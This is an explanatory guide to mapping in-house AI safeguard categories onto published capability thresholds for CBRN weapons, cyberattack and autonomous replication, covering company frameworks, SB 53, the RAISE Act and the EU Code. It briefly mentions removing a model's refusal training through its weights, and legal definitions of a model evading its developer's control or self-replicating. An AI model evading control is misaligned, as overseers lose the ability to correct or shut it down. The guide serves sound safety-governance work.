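# Mapping an organisation's own AI safeguards to published capability thresholds for CBRN, cyberattack and autonomous replication

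## What a capability threshold is, and why other organisations borrow it

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, described in advance, at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards. One common threshold is the ability to help a person with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, publish their thresholds in documents called frontier AI frameworks, along with the tests they run and the precautions they promise. Most thresholds concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattack, or some form of machine autonomy. An early example of an autonomy threshold is autonomous replication, an AI system's ability to obtain resources and run copies of itself without human help. Many other organisations test and restrict AI systems under their own categories.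 A mapping is a written record of how each of these categories relates to each published threshold.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposed the practice in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. In October, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit, ministers obtained safety policies from leading companies and promoted "responsible capability scaling", the name used in the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. OpenAI's first framework also appeared late that year. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks with thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies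 in December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds. Companies revise these policies often, so a mapping that gives no version number soon becomes unclear. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, five of them from 2026.

### The if-then structure

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which an AI model would make a particular threat real. The developer derives it from a threat model, an account of who could cause which harm with an AI system and by what steps. The developer then sets tests for that ability and safeguards that must be in place if a model has it. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from a foreign-policy think tank, gives the basic form as "if an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place", and adds that the developer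 delays release or further development if the mitigations are not ready.

The primer's worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. Few people can produce one, partly because few can consult an expert, and a model that could stand in for the expert would enlarge that group. The relevant capability is advising a malicious actor interactively, well enough to give the actor a substantial chance of success. In the example, a developer may deploy a model with this capability only where a determined actor would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because anyone who holds the weights may be able to undo the model's training to refuse.

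Four terms recur in definitions of this kind: baseline, uplift, elicitation and safeguard. Suppose 100 untrained people try to repair a washing machine with a manual and a search engine, and 20 succeed. Another 100 have the same help plus an AI assistant, and 50 succeed. The baseline is the tools and knowledge people have without the AI system, here the manual and the search engine. Uplift is how much more they achieve with it, here 30 more repairs per 100 people, or 2.5 times as many. Most published thresholds use neither measure and refer instead to "meaningful" or "significant" help. If the first group could also phone a repairer, 45 might succeed, and the uplift would fall to 5 per 100 even though the assistant was just as good. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out everything the model can do. If they had shown the second group how to photograph the error code and ask follow-up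 questions, perhaps 65 would have succeeded. A safeguard is a measure that lowers risk, such as a filter that blocks advice on opening the casing. The filter changes the help users get without changing what the model can do.

The ideal test of whether a model helps people make weapons, as the Carnegie Endowment describes it, would give determined people without relevant expertise a model, basic equipment and some months, and compare them with a control group. Nobody can run this test, because it would also produce weapons. Developers therefore approximate it with laboratory tasks that use harmless stand-ins or, at much lower cost, with written questions to the model. The written questions are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that fails them probably lacks the harder ability, provided that the testers made a serious effort to draw out what it can do. A pass is only weak evidence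 of that ability, and the model may just have memorised similar questions from its training data.

Because of this, developers often set an alert level, a test result below the threshold that triggers closer examination. The margin gives them time to prepare safeguards. It also means that once a model passes all the easy tests, the developer can no longer cite failure on them as evidence of safety. It must either run expensive tests or make a precautionary designation, treating the threshold as reached because it cannot rule that out. An organisation that borrows the threshold and reads that a model "reached" it should find out whether the model passed the alert level, showed the capability in further tests, or received a precautionary designation.

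### Content categories, risk thresholds and compute thresholds

An organisation outside the frontier companies is more likely to begin with a content category, a class of requests that a system should refuse. AILuminate, a benchmark by the engineering consortium MLCommons, has a well-known list of twelve hazard categories. The "indiscriminate weapons" category covers CBRN weapons and high-yield explosives, according to the AI Alliance's *MLCommons Taxonomy of Hazards*. MLCommons has written over 24,000 test prompts per language, half public and half private, and automated evaluators judge the responses. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reports that the benchmark primarily measures a system's propensity to respond hazardously to malicious or vulnerable users.

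A model's propensity to give hazardous answers doesn't show how capable it is. A small, weak model may answer every question about nerve agents with material found in any encyclopaedia, so it fails the content test but provides no uplift. A very strong model with good refusal training may pass the content test and still be above a CBRN threshold, because the threshold concerns what the model could do without the refusals. An organisation that writes "indiscriminate weapons = CBRN threshold" in its mapping treats a refusal rate as a measure of skill. The OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0* notes that the benchmark can test either a bare model or a whole system with its filters, but even the bare-model result measures responses to hazardous prompts.

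CBRN is one of twelve risks in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the generative-AI profile numbered AI 600-1. The risk's full name includes the words "Information or Capabilities", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, but the entry sets no capability level that a model could reach or fall short of. It is a heading under which an organisation picks from suggested actions. METR counts xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds, but xAI's biology and chemistry criterion also sets no capability level. In the version of xAI's framework that METR excerpted in December 2025, the criterion was an answer rate below one in twenty on restricted questions, which measures refusal.

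A risk threshold limits the probability and size of harm. Aviation has them, in the form of an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A simplified formula shows how a capability threshold relates to this. Let *N* be the number of people who attempt some attack in a year, *H* the average harm if an attempt succeeds, *p*₀ the chance of success at the baseline and *p*₁ the chance with the AI system. The expected harm that the system adds is then

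*N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H*.

A risk threshold limits the whole product, while a capability threshold mainly concerns the bracket, which is the uplift, and leaves *N* and *H* to the threat model. This separation is imperfect because a model could also raise *N* by encouraging more people to try, or *H* by making a worse weapon possible. Nobody has good figures for *N*, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, lists the lack of historical data among the reasons risk thresholds are hard to use for AI in its issue brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

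Compute thresholds are the easiest to apply and the least informative. They measure the computation used to train a model, because more computation has so far tended to produce more ability. The Frontier Model Forum recommends them at best as a first filter, since they can miss small models with dangerous abilities and catch large harmless ones. They are also less useful to a firm that buys or fine-tunes a model, because the firm chooses its tools and users after the figure is set, and those choices barely change it.

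The same brief calls capability thresholds a compromise, closer to actual hazards than compute is and easier to measure than risk. That seems right, but they leave out context. If two firms run the same model, one behind a login for forty chemists and the other open to the public, the model falls on the same side of the capability threshold in both cases.

### Before safeguards and after them

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), frameworks typically use two kinds of threshold in sequence. An "enabling capability threshold" identifies an ability that could enable extreme harm if the developer deployed the model without additional safeguards. A model that crosses it will not necessarily cause harm in its planned setting, but the developer must examine the risk more closely and often strengthen the safeguards. An "acceptable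 training or deployment threshold" then determines whether the developer may continue training the model or release it with its safeguards in place. That decision takes into account the test results, the expected strength of the safeguards and society's ability to absorb an attack.

For mapping, only the enabling kind counts as a capability threshold. The two kinds are easy to confuse because developers use the same labels for both. In the framework that the report surveyed in June 2025, OpenAI's "High" marked a level of ability, while Meta's "High" marked the level of risk in a proposed deployment, which could differ between a closed service and a release of the weights. An in-house category such as "approved for staff use with filters on" is of Meta's kind, since it describes a system after safeguards. Equating it with OpenAI's "High" would confuse a judgement about one deployment with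 the model's ability, which is an input to that judgement.

The baseline can also move at this second stage. Some developers judge residual risk against a fixed point in time, others against whatever tools are already available, including competitors' models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a fixed baseline may put a careful developer at a disadvantage while others press ahead, and a moving one permits "risk creep", in which many releases each add too little risk to count but the total still grows. An organisation that borrows a threshold can therefore find that the developer has relaxed a safeguard without changing the wording of the capability threshold.

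### Who borrows thresholds

Organisations usually borrow thresholds because developing their own takes too much work. Threat modelling requires forecasting studies, workshops with weapons and security specialists, and tabletop exercises, and a hospital group or a software firm will not repeat all that for one chatbot. Published thresholds also provide terms that suppliers, customers and regulators already use to describe models. How an organisation can use the thresholds depends on its access to the model.

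| Borrower | Can observe | Can control |
|---|---|---|
| Firm using a bought model | Responses of the finished product, its own logs, whatever the supplier discloses | Users, tools, permissions, its own filters, the contract |
| Firm fine-tuning open weights | The model with or without refusals, its own added data; seldom the original training data | Its own version and who may use it, but no other copy |
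| Smaller developer | Training data, computation, every version of the model | Training, release, protection of the weights |
| Outside evaluator | What the developer's grant of access and time allows | Design of the tests, but not the release |
| Public body | What law, agreement or purchase contract obliges others to show | Rules, purchasing, sometimes enforcement |

A firm that buys its model can learn the least about what the model can do. When the product declines a question, the firm cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the supplier's safeguards held it back. The firm can test the system as deployed (the model together with its tools, permissions, filters and users), but it depends largely on the supplier's word for whether the model has reached a capability threshold. *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024),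 a commentary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, suggests writing transparency obligations into the procurement agreement as a partial remedy.

A firm that downloads an open-weight model can train away the refusals and measure the model's underlying capabilities, much as a malicious user could, but it may have no supplier's threshold to start from. METR's undated *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, which both release open-weight models, among the Seoul signatories without a published framework, though either may have published one since. Fine-tuning can also change what a model can do. If a firm trains a model on biological data, the model may gain an ability that the original developer never tested for, and the developer's result then no longer covers the firm's version.

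That concern appears in METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers. Such a developer has full access to its model but mainly lacks the money for large human trials, so the template starts with cheap benchmarks. The developer may presume its model is safe with respect to catastrophic risk while three conditions hold: its general benchmark scores stay behind the frontier of early 2024, its scores on hazard-related benchmarks stay well below those of human experts and frontier models of that time, and it has had no special training on chemical or biological data. If any condition fails, the developer begins fuller evaluations. It repeats them at least every six months, and for any model with four times the effective training computation of the last one evaluated. METR offers early 2024 only as an example of a reference date, and a developer who still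 used it in late 2026 might have to run the fuller evaluations on quite an ordinary model.

An outside evaluator borrows a threshold to test someone else's model against it, and the quality of the test is limited by the evaluator's access. The Seoul text asks companies to consider results from independent evaluators "as appropriate", which leaves the terms open. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists what a fuller disclosure would contain, including which external bodies a developer has contracted, what resources they have, and how many weeks or months they get. A finding that a model "did not reach" a threshold is weaker after a few days of testing than after three months.

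Public bodies borrow capability thresholds when they buy AI systems, test them and write rules for them. Governments at Seoul aimed to develop shared proposals on severe risks with companies, civil society and academics, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, and some legislation now relies on the companies' own frameworks. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of these frameworks and found commitments so vague that an outsider could hardly predict a company's decisions or determine whether it had kept its commitments. A company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would score 54%, three times the median. Developers have since published fuller versions, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* still finds that the frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and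 clear decision authority. A public body that writes such a threshold into a rule or a tender has to define the missing details itself.

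## Choosing which published definitions to map to

An organisation has to decide what its mapping is for before it chooses which definitions to use. It may want to rely on a developer's finding about a model, decide when to tighten its own safeguards, or meet a legal or contractual duty. These uses call for different texts, and a mapping made for one can mislead a colleague who later uses it for another.

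Suppose a hospital group licenses a model from Anthropic and wants assurance that the model gives little help with biological weapons. Like other buyers, the group depends on its supplier's finding, so it must map to the version of Anthropic's framework that applied when Anthropic made the finding. A clearer definition from another company would not help, because Anthropic did not assess the model against it. The version matters because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists two thresholds that the company had updated since its previous risk report, one for automated AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. If the earlier report placed a model below either threshold, that finding holds only for the old wording.

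A company that wants a trigger for its own safeguards has more freedom. For example, a biotech software company that fine-tunes an open-weight model and has to decide when to restrict access to it can pick whichever definition fits its threat model and its means of testing. It can take the biological definition from one developer and the cyber definition from another. It can also set its trigger lower, since frontier developers reserve most of their thresholds for catastrophic harm. But the definition only describes the threshold, so the company has to design the tests itself. Anthropic writes in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The company should copy the chosen wording into its own policy with a date, so that if the developer later edits the threshold, the company's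 trigger stays the same until the company decides to change it.

An organisation with a legal duty must use the definition that the duty specifies. If a software supplier has promised a bank to report any model that poses a "catastrophic risk" under California law, it has to use the statute as amended and cannot substitute a company framework, even a stricter one. If a contract instead refers to OpenAI's "High" level without a version number, the parties may later disagree about whether they meant the definition in force when they signed or whatever OpenAI publishes afterwards. A sentence in the contract stating which version applies would resolve this.

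An organisation with several of these needs should keep a separate column for each. The hospital group might rely on Anthropic's finding about biological weapons and also have its own, much lower trigger for restricting staff access. If it puts both in one cell, a reader may take "below Anthropic's threshold" to mean "no restriction needed".

### Definitions in law

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. However, the two state laws define the kind and size of harm and leave developers to work out which capabilities would make it possible.

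SB 53, in full the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes from a single incident: death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

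- The model gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The cyberattack clause in the California definition covers only attacks that the model carries out without meaningful oversight. It does not cover a model that coaches a human hacker through an attack, so an in-house category such as "assistance with hacking" overlaps very little with the clause.

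The statute also sets its own baseline by excluding harm from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, its term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. A developer can cite a textbook or a website but cannot argue that a competitor's model would have given the same answer. The moving baselines described earlier allow that argument.

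The California definition sets a minimum for *H* in the earlier formula for added harm but gives no figure for uplift. A developer whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and whose group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must publish a framework with its own thresholds for judging whether a model could pose such a risk. SB 53 itself sets no capability level for an in-house category to match. An organisation can record that its category concerns the same kind of harm, but has to look for the capability level in a developer's framework.

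Statutes also need version control, as New York's RAISE Act shows. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 used the term "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced this with "catastrophic risk", following California's definition and its figures of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. Anyone using a 2025 summary is therefore likely to copy the wrong number. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

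The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives no number of deaths or sum of money. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter concerns models with "systemic risk", a status the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. It specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

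- CBRN, which covers attacks and accidents that a model makes easier or more damaging.
- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Self-replication is among the possible sources that the Code lists.
- Cyber offence, which covers help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation, which covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among people who take high-stakes decisions.

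For each of these risks, a signatory must define "systemic risk tiers", which are levels based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The Code does not supply the tiers, so "tier 2" may mean different things at different companies. A mapping to the Code can use its four headings directly, but for anything more detailed it must name the signatory and the version of its framework. Harmful manipulation has no counterpart in the state definitions. An organisation whose categories cover only CBRN, cyberattack and autonomy should record harmful manipulation as unmapped, so that readers do not assume the categories cover all four risks.

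### When modifying a model makes a firm its provider

Most organisations that adopt other organisations' thresholds have no duties under these provisions, which bind the developers of large models. But in the EU, a firm that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of a new one. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

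If a model was trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the level for presumed systemic risk, the limit for fine-tuning it is a third of that, or 2 × 10²⁴. A firm that fine-tunes it with 5 × 10²² operations, less than one per cent of the original figure, does not become a provider. If the firm neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the guidelines set a fixed limit instead. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², which the same firm would exceed. For a model with systemic risk, it is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A firm that fine-tunes on a large scale should therefore ask its supplier for the training computation, or estimate it from the model's size and training data, and keep a record of the figure.

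A firm that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only its modification. If the modified model has systemic risk, the firm also takes on the corresponding safety duties and may need its own risk tiers. The Commission expected few modifications to meet the criterion at first.

The rule determines who has a legal duty, but it is a poor guide to danger. Fine-tuning on biological data can make a developer's test result out of date, yet it may take only a tiny fraction of the original computation. A firm that does it may have no duties as a model provider but still have good reason to map its model to a CBRN threshold for its own safeguards.

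### Why company definitions differ from legal ones

Anthropic does not use California's definition of catastrophic risk in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In a footnote to version 3.4, the company says it uses the term "in its plain meaning rather than adopting any specific statutory definition". Its examples are existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, which are far larger than an incident with 51 deaths, which could meet California's definition. Anthropic handles the statutory terms in separate compliance documents, and it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025. A customer who wants to know where Anthropic stands under that law should read the framework, because a finding under the Responsible Scaling Policy does not establish this.

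The two also differ in coverage. Anthropic's policy has four thresholds, and none of them is for cyberattack, which SB 53 names expressly.

Anthropic's lobbying shows that it fits its definitions to their purpose. In October 2026, Politico reported that the company had pitched a draft federal bill. According to BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, which relayed the report, the government could block a model under the bill only where the danger was both foreseeable and imminent, and where the model threatened to kill or severely injure more than 50 people or to cause damage above $1 billion. So Anthropic relies on plain meaning in a policy that its own staff apply and revise, but uses figures in a bill that a judge would have to apply.

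The draft reportedly mirrors SB 53, but it matches the California law's figures more closely than its test, requiring an "imminent" risk where SB 53 requires a "material" one. As CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes it, the draft also covers biological weapons but does not mention chemical, radiological or nuclear ones. A mapping that recorded only "50 people or $1 billion" would treat the two definitions as the same threshold.

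### Keeping track of versions

Anthropic issued versions 3.0 to 3.4 of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Versions 3.1 (2 April) and 3.4 changed the threshold for automated research, and version 3.3 (26 May) changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.2 (29 April) dealt with outside review and governance. Version 3.4 is the latest on METR's list of published policies.

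The size of a change is hard to judge from a company's announcement. On its policy web page, Anthropic (2026) called the changes in version 3.1 minor and wrote that they did not significantly alter the substance. In the policy's changelog, it described them as mostly clarifications but added that the rewording of the research threshold "involves some substantive changes". One phrase in version 3.0 could mean either twice the rate of progress in AI or twice the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic chose the rate of progress. An organisation that had used the productivity reading in March had a faulty mapping, and the web page alone gave it little reason to check it.

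The meaning of a published label can change between versions. Anthropic's "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, at first referred both to models and to the safeguards around them. From version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024, they referred only to groups of safeguards. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has used them to describe its current protections, and no longer to set out what future models will need. A contract that mentions "an ASL-3 model" could therefore mean different things depending on its date.

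Safeguards can also change while the threshold stays the same. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic edited a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, but left the capability thresholds unchanged. Other commitments are set outside the policy, in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic updates on a separate schedule. The column of the threshold table that describes Anthropic's own plans draws partly on this document. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 19 October the company removed a goal for testing its safeguards, which it had completed on 6 October. The policy remained at version 3.4.

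A mapping therefore needs a dated reference record for every published threshold it uses. The table lists what each record must contain and gives the hospital group's entry for one of Anthropic's thresholds as an example.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Issuer, title, version, effective date | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
| Saved copy | The file itself, with the date of download |
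| Exact passage | Section 1, left-hand column, "Novel chemical/biological weapons production" |
| Wording | Full text, including its four footnotes |
| Status | Voluntary company policy |
| History of the passage | Revised in 3.3; changelog for 3.4 lists no further revision |
| Linked documents | Frontier Safety Roadmap, as changed on 19 October 2026 |
| Finding relied on | Risk Report of August 2026, with the model, the coverage date and the policy version |
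| Purpose and owner | Reliance on the supplier's finding; a named member of staff |
| Next check | Every three months, and at each new model, risk report or policy version |

Three of these entries are easy to get wrong. The exact passage matters because Anthropic's table has separate columns for the threshold, the company's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic states that it cannot commit unilaterally to the industry recommendations, so it is a mistake to quote that column as Anthropic's promise. The footnotes matter because they contain parts of the definition, including the year of the AI models used as a baseline. The coverage date matters because a risk report describes Anthropic's models as they stood on a date up to 30 days before publication. The report does not cover a model released after that date, even if the hospital group was already using it when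 the report was published.

The organisation should save the published document as well as the link. A copy of Anthropic's web page from 26 May ends at version 3.3, so anyone relying on it in August would have missed the July revision. When a new version appears, the owner compares the saved passage with the new one. If the wording and footnotes are the same, only the version number needs changing. Anthropic also publishes marked-up comparisons for many updates, although its web page lists none for the complete rewrite in 3.0. After 3.0, a firm that had mapped only the novel-weapons threshold would have had one revision to study, compared with two for a firm that had mapped only the automated research threshold. Old entries should stay in the organisation's records because past decisions were based on them.

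### The state of common scales

Much of this work would be unnecessary if governments set one common scale. The US government has something similar, but it is not public. An executive order of June 2026 asked companies to voluntarily give federal agencies access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House finalised a framework for testing these models by the beginning of August but had still not published it in September. Companies need not disclose the results or whether they took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process productive, but a customer cannot map safeguards to that statement because the standards the government applied are not public.

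China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) in September. An appendix sets out principles for grading AI safety risks, so a firm that operates in China may want a column for it. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in regulation, starting with the need to define harms and acceptable risks. The UK's AI Security Institute is due to propose international technical standards, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. In California, a panel of experts recommended in November that the state set its own safety standards that refer to national and international ones, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). That would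 help with mapping only if such national or international standards exist.

The most direct proposal for a shared scale is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short American policy outline from November that names no sponsor or bill. It says that AI has "no common measuring stick" and that a handful of developers write their own. Under the proposal, the standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and loss of control, along with the safeguards each level requires. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners inside the companies would then check whether the safeguards matched each model's risk.

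The outline uses the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels as templates. The nuclear categories depend largely on how much radioactive material a facility holds, which inspectors can measure. There is no comparable physical quantity for an AI model's ability, and test results vary with elicitation. Biosafety levels describe containment, and laboratories decide which level an organism needs in a separate risk assessment. Agencies that copied only the levels would have a common list of safeguards but no common way to decide which models need them. Six months looks short for developing one, since companies with full access to their own models keep rewriting their thresholds.

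If agencies did manage it, an organisation could map its categories once to the federal levels, and each developer could do the same. For now the outline has no legal force, and the accord that leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and want binding rules, but according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), they would probably struggle to pass them, partly because Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

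## Comparing two definitions part by part

Once an organisation has the exact wording of a published threshold, it can compare it with one of its own categories. This is easier if it splits both definitions into the same ten parts, compares each part separately and then works out how the whole definitions relate. Comparing them only as wholes rarely works because differences are easy to miss. For example, most people would say that "hazardous chemistry" and "help with chemical weapons" more or less match, because they sound alike.

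### The parts of a definition

| Part | Question | Examples of different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Which weapon, attack or event does the definition concern? | Chemical weapons; any dangerous chemical |
| Actor | Who uses the model? | A novice; a team of experts |
| Baseline | What does the actor have without the model? | The tools of 2021; today's internet and AI models |
| Degree of help | How much more must the actor achieve? | Any usable detail; a "significant" gain |
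| Stages | How much of the task must the help cover? | Planning only; everything up to use |
| Size of harm | How bad must the result be? | One injury; at least 100 casualties |
| Reliability | How often must the help work? | Once; in most attempts |
| Object of the test | Does the definition concern the bare model or the system as deployed? | The model without refusals; the product with its filters |
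| Standard of proof | What evidence settles the matter? | A confirmed finding; failure to rule it out |
| Response | What must the organisation do then? | Adjust a filter; stop the release |

Published thresholds often leave some of these questions open. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) broke developers' cyber thresholds into recurring elements, such as the attacker's skill and whether the model automates the whole attack. They found undefined words like "meaningful" and "material", and comparisons without a clear baseline. It was often unclear whether a threshold concerned the model alone or its use by a particular kind of user. Where a developer gives no answer, the organisation should write "not stated" rather than guess, because later readers may mistake a guess for the developer's wording.

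The actor is easy to get wrong because a finding about how much a model helps novices doesn't show how much it helps experts, or vice versa. A clear explanation of a standard procedure may help a novice a great deal and an expert not at all, while an advanced design idea may help an expert but be of no use to a novice.

In the earlier washing-machine example, the same assistant provided less uplift once people could also phone a repairer. For the same reason, a threshold is easier to reach when uplift is measured against the tools of 2021 than against today's tools.

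*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models an attack as a chain of stages and multiplies the chances of getting through each stage, given success in the earlier ones. If a task has four stages with chances of 50%, 20%, 10% and 50%, the chance of completing it is 0.5%. An AI model that raises the first stage to 100% increases the overall chance to only 1%, but an in-house test that covered only that stage would record complete success. Where a stage has alternative routes, the chance of getting through is higher than for any single route. Two independent routes at 20% each give a 36% chance, so a category that covers only one of them misses part of the risk.

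Thresholds differ in whether they specify an amount of harm. According to Anterola and colleagues, Google DeepMind's cyber threshold requires additional expected harm on a severe scale, while OpenAI's "High" threshold describes only what the model can do. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

The standard of proof and the response don't change what a definition covers, but they affect how a reader should interpret a developer's finding. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" in biology and chemistry as a precaution, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold. A developer that used the same definition but waited for confirmation would have reported the model as below the threshold.

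### Five relations and the reasons for them

The US standards agency NIST has a method for comparing documents of this kind, which Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) describe in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*. They wrote it for cybersecurity and privacy but expect it to work for other written material. One of its styles uses five relations from set theory. Under this style, an in-house category can be the same as a published threshold ("equal"), narrower ("subset of"), broader ("superset of"), overlapping ("intersects with") or unrelated ("no relationship").

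These relations depend on which cases each definition covers, where a case is any possible instance of a model giving a user some help. The category is narrower than the threshold if the threshold covers all of the category's cases and others besides. It is broader if the reverse holds. The two overlap if they share some cases and each also has cases of its own. The record should always put the category first, because reversing the order changes "narrower" to "broader".

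A case must satisfy every part of a definition in order to count. This gives a simple rule for combining the parts:

- If the category is broader on at least one part and equal on the rest, it is broader overall.
- If it is narrower on at least one part and equal on the rest, it is narrower overall.
- If it is broader on some parts and narrower on others, the definitions normally overlap.
- If they have nothing in common on one essential part, such as the hazard, there is no relation, however well the other parts agree.

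Scarfone and colleagues require each relation to come with a basis, which can be the wording, the meaning or the practical result of the two texts. Their example is two NIST security requirements that are nearly identical, except that one refers to authorised "users" and the other to authorised "individuals". The two overlap in wording, but in meaning they are equal if both words refer to the same people, and the first is narrower if users are only some of the individuals. Someone who reads "equal" in a mapping therefore needs to know which basis its author used.

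The same problem affects capability thresholds. Anterola and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe their lower biological thresholds in similar terms, but called this agreement "only textual". A mapping could fairly record a close match in wording, but that match does not show that the three companies would reach the same finding about the same model.

Scarfone and colleagues also advise authors to write down why they chose each relation, so that other experts can check the choice and users of the mapping don't have to guess. The written reason also helps when a threshold changes. If an entry reads "broader, because the threshold is limited to novices", and the developer removes the word "novice", the mapping's owner knows which entry to revisit.

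"Overlapping" needs the fullest explanation because the word doesn't show what the two definitions share. The NIST method works best where few pairs overlap, but in-house categories will often overlap with capability thresholds. Splitting the definitions into parts helps because two actors or two baselines are easier to rank than two whole definitions. Before mapping everything, the organisation should try a small sample, compare it in both directions and ask a second expert to review it.

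### What a test result shows

"Pass" and "fail" are confusing here because a model passes a capability test by showing the ability, but passes a safety test by not showing it. It is clearer to call a result positive if the test brings out something that counts under the in-house category and negative if it doesn't, which makes a failed safety test a positive result.

| Category compared with threshold | Positive result | Negative result |
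|---|---|---|
| Equal | Threshold reached | Threshold not reached |
| Narrower | Threshold reached | Settles nothing |
| Broader | Settles nothing, unless the case found also counts under the threshold | Threshold not reached |
| Overlapping | Settles nothing, unless the case found also counts under the threshold | Settles nothing |
| None | Settles nothing | Settles nothing |

Suppose a university has a category called "dangerous biology", which covers any advice that could cause an infection. It compares this with a narrower threshold for helping novices make known biological weapons. A model that gives bad advice about storing samples fails the university's safety test, but this doesn't show that it has crossed the threshold, which doesn't cover careless storage advice. Reporting a crossing might set off notices and restrictions meant for a far more serious finding. A negative result would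 be more informative, because a model that could give no help with anything in the category couldn't give the help that the threshold describes either.

A bank might have the opposite problem, a category narrower than the published threshold. It tests whether a model with its refusals removed can break into a copy of the bank's network from start to finish without human help. OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold covers automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", and also automating the discovery and exploitation of relevant vulnerabilities. If the model succeeds repeatedly and the network is reasonably well defended, the bank has good grounds to treat the threshold as reached. If the model fails, it may still be able to break into other networks, or to find and exploit vulnerabilities without completing a whole operation. In that case, the bank can report that the model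 didn't break into this network, but not that it is below "High".

These rules assume that the test covers the whole category and that the testers made a serious effort at elicitation. A broad category may have a narrow test. If the university's questions were all about food hygiene, a negative result would show nothing about weapons, whatever the category was called. The organisation should therefore compare the threshold with its test questions as well as the category's definition.

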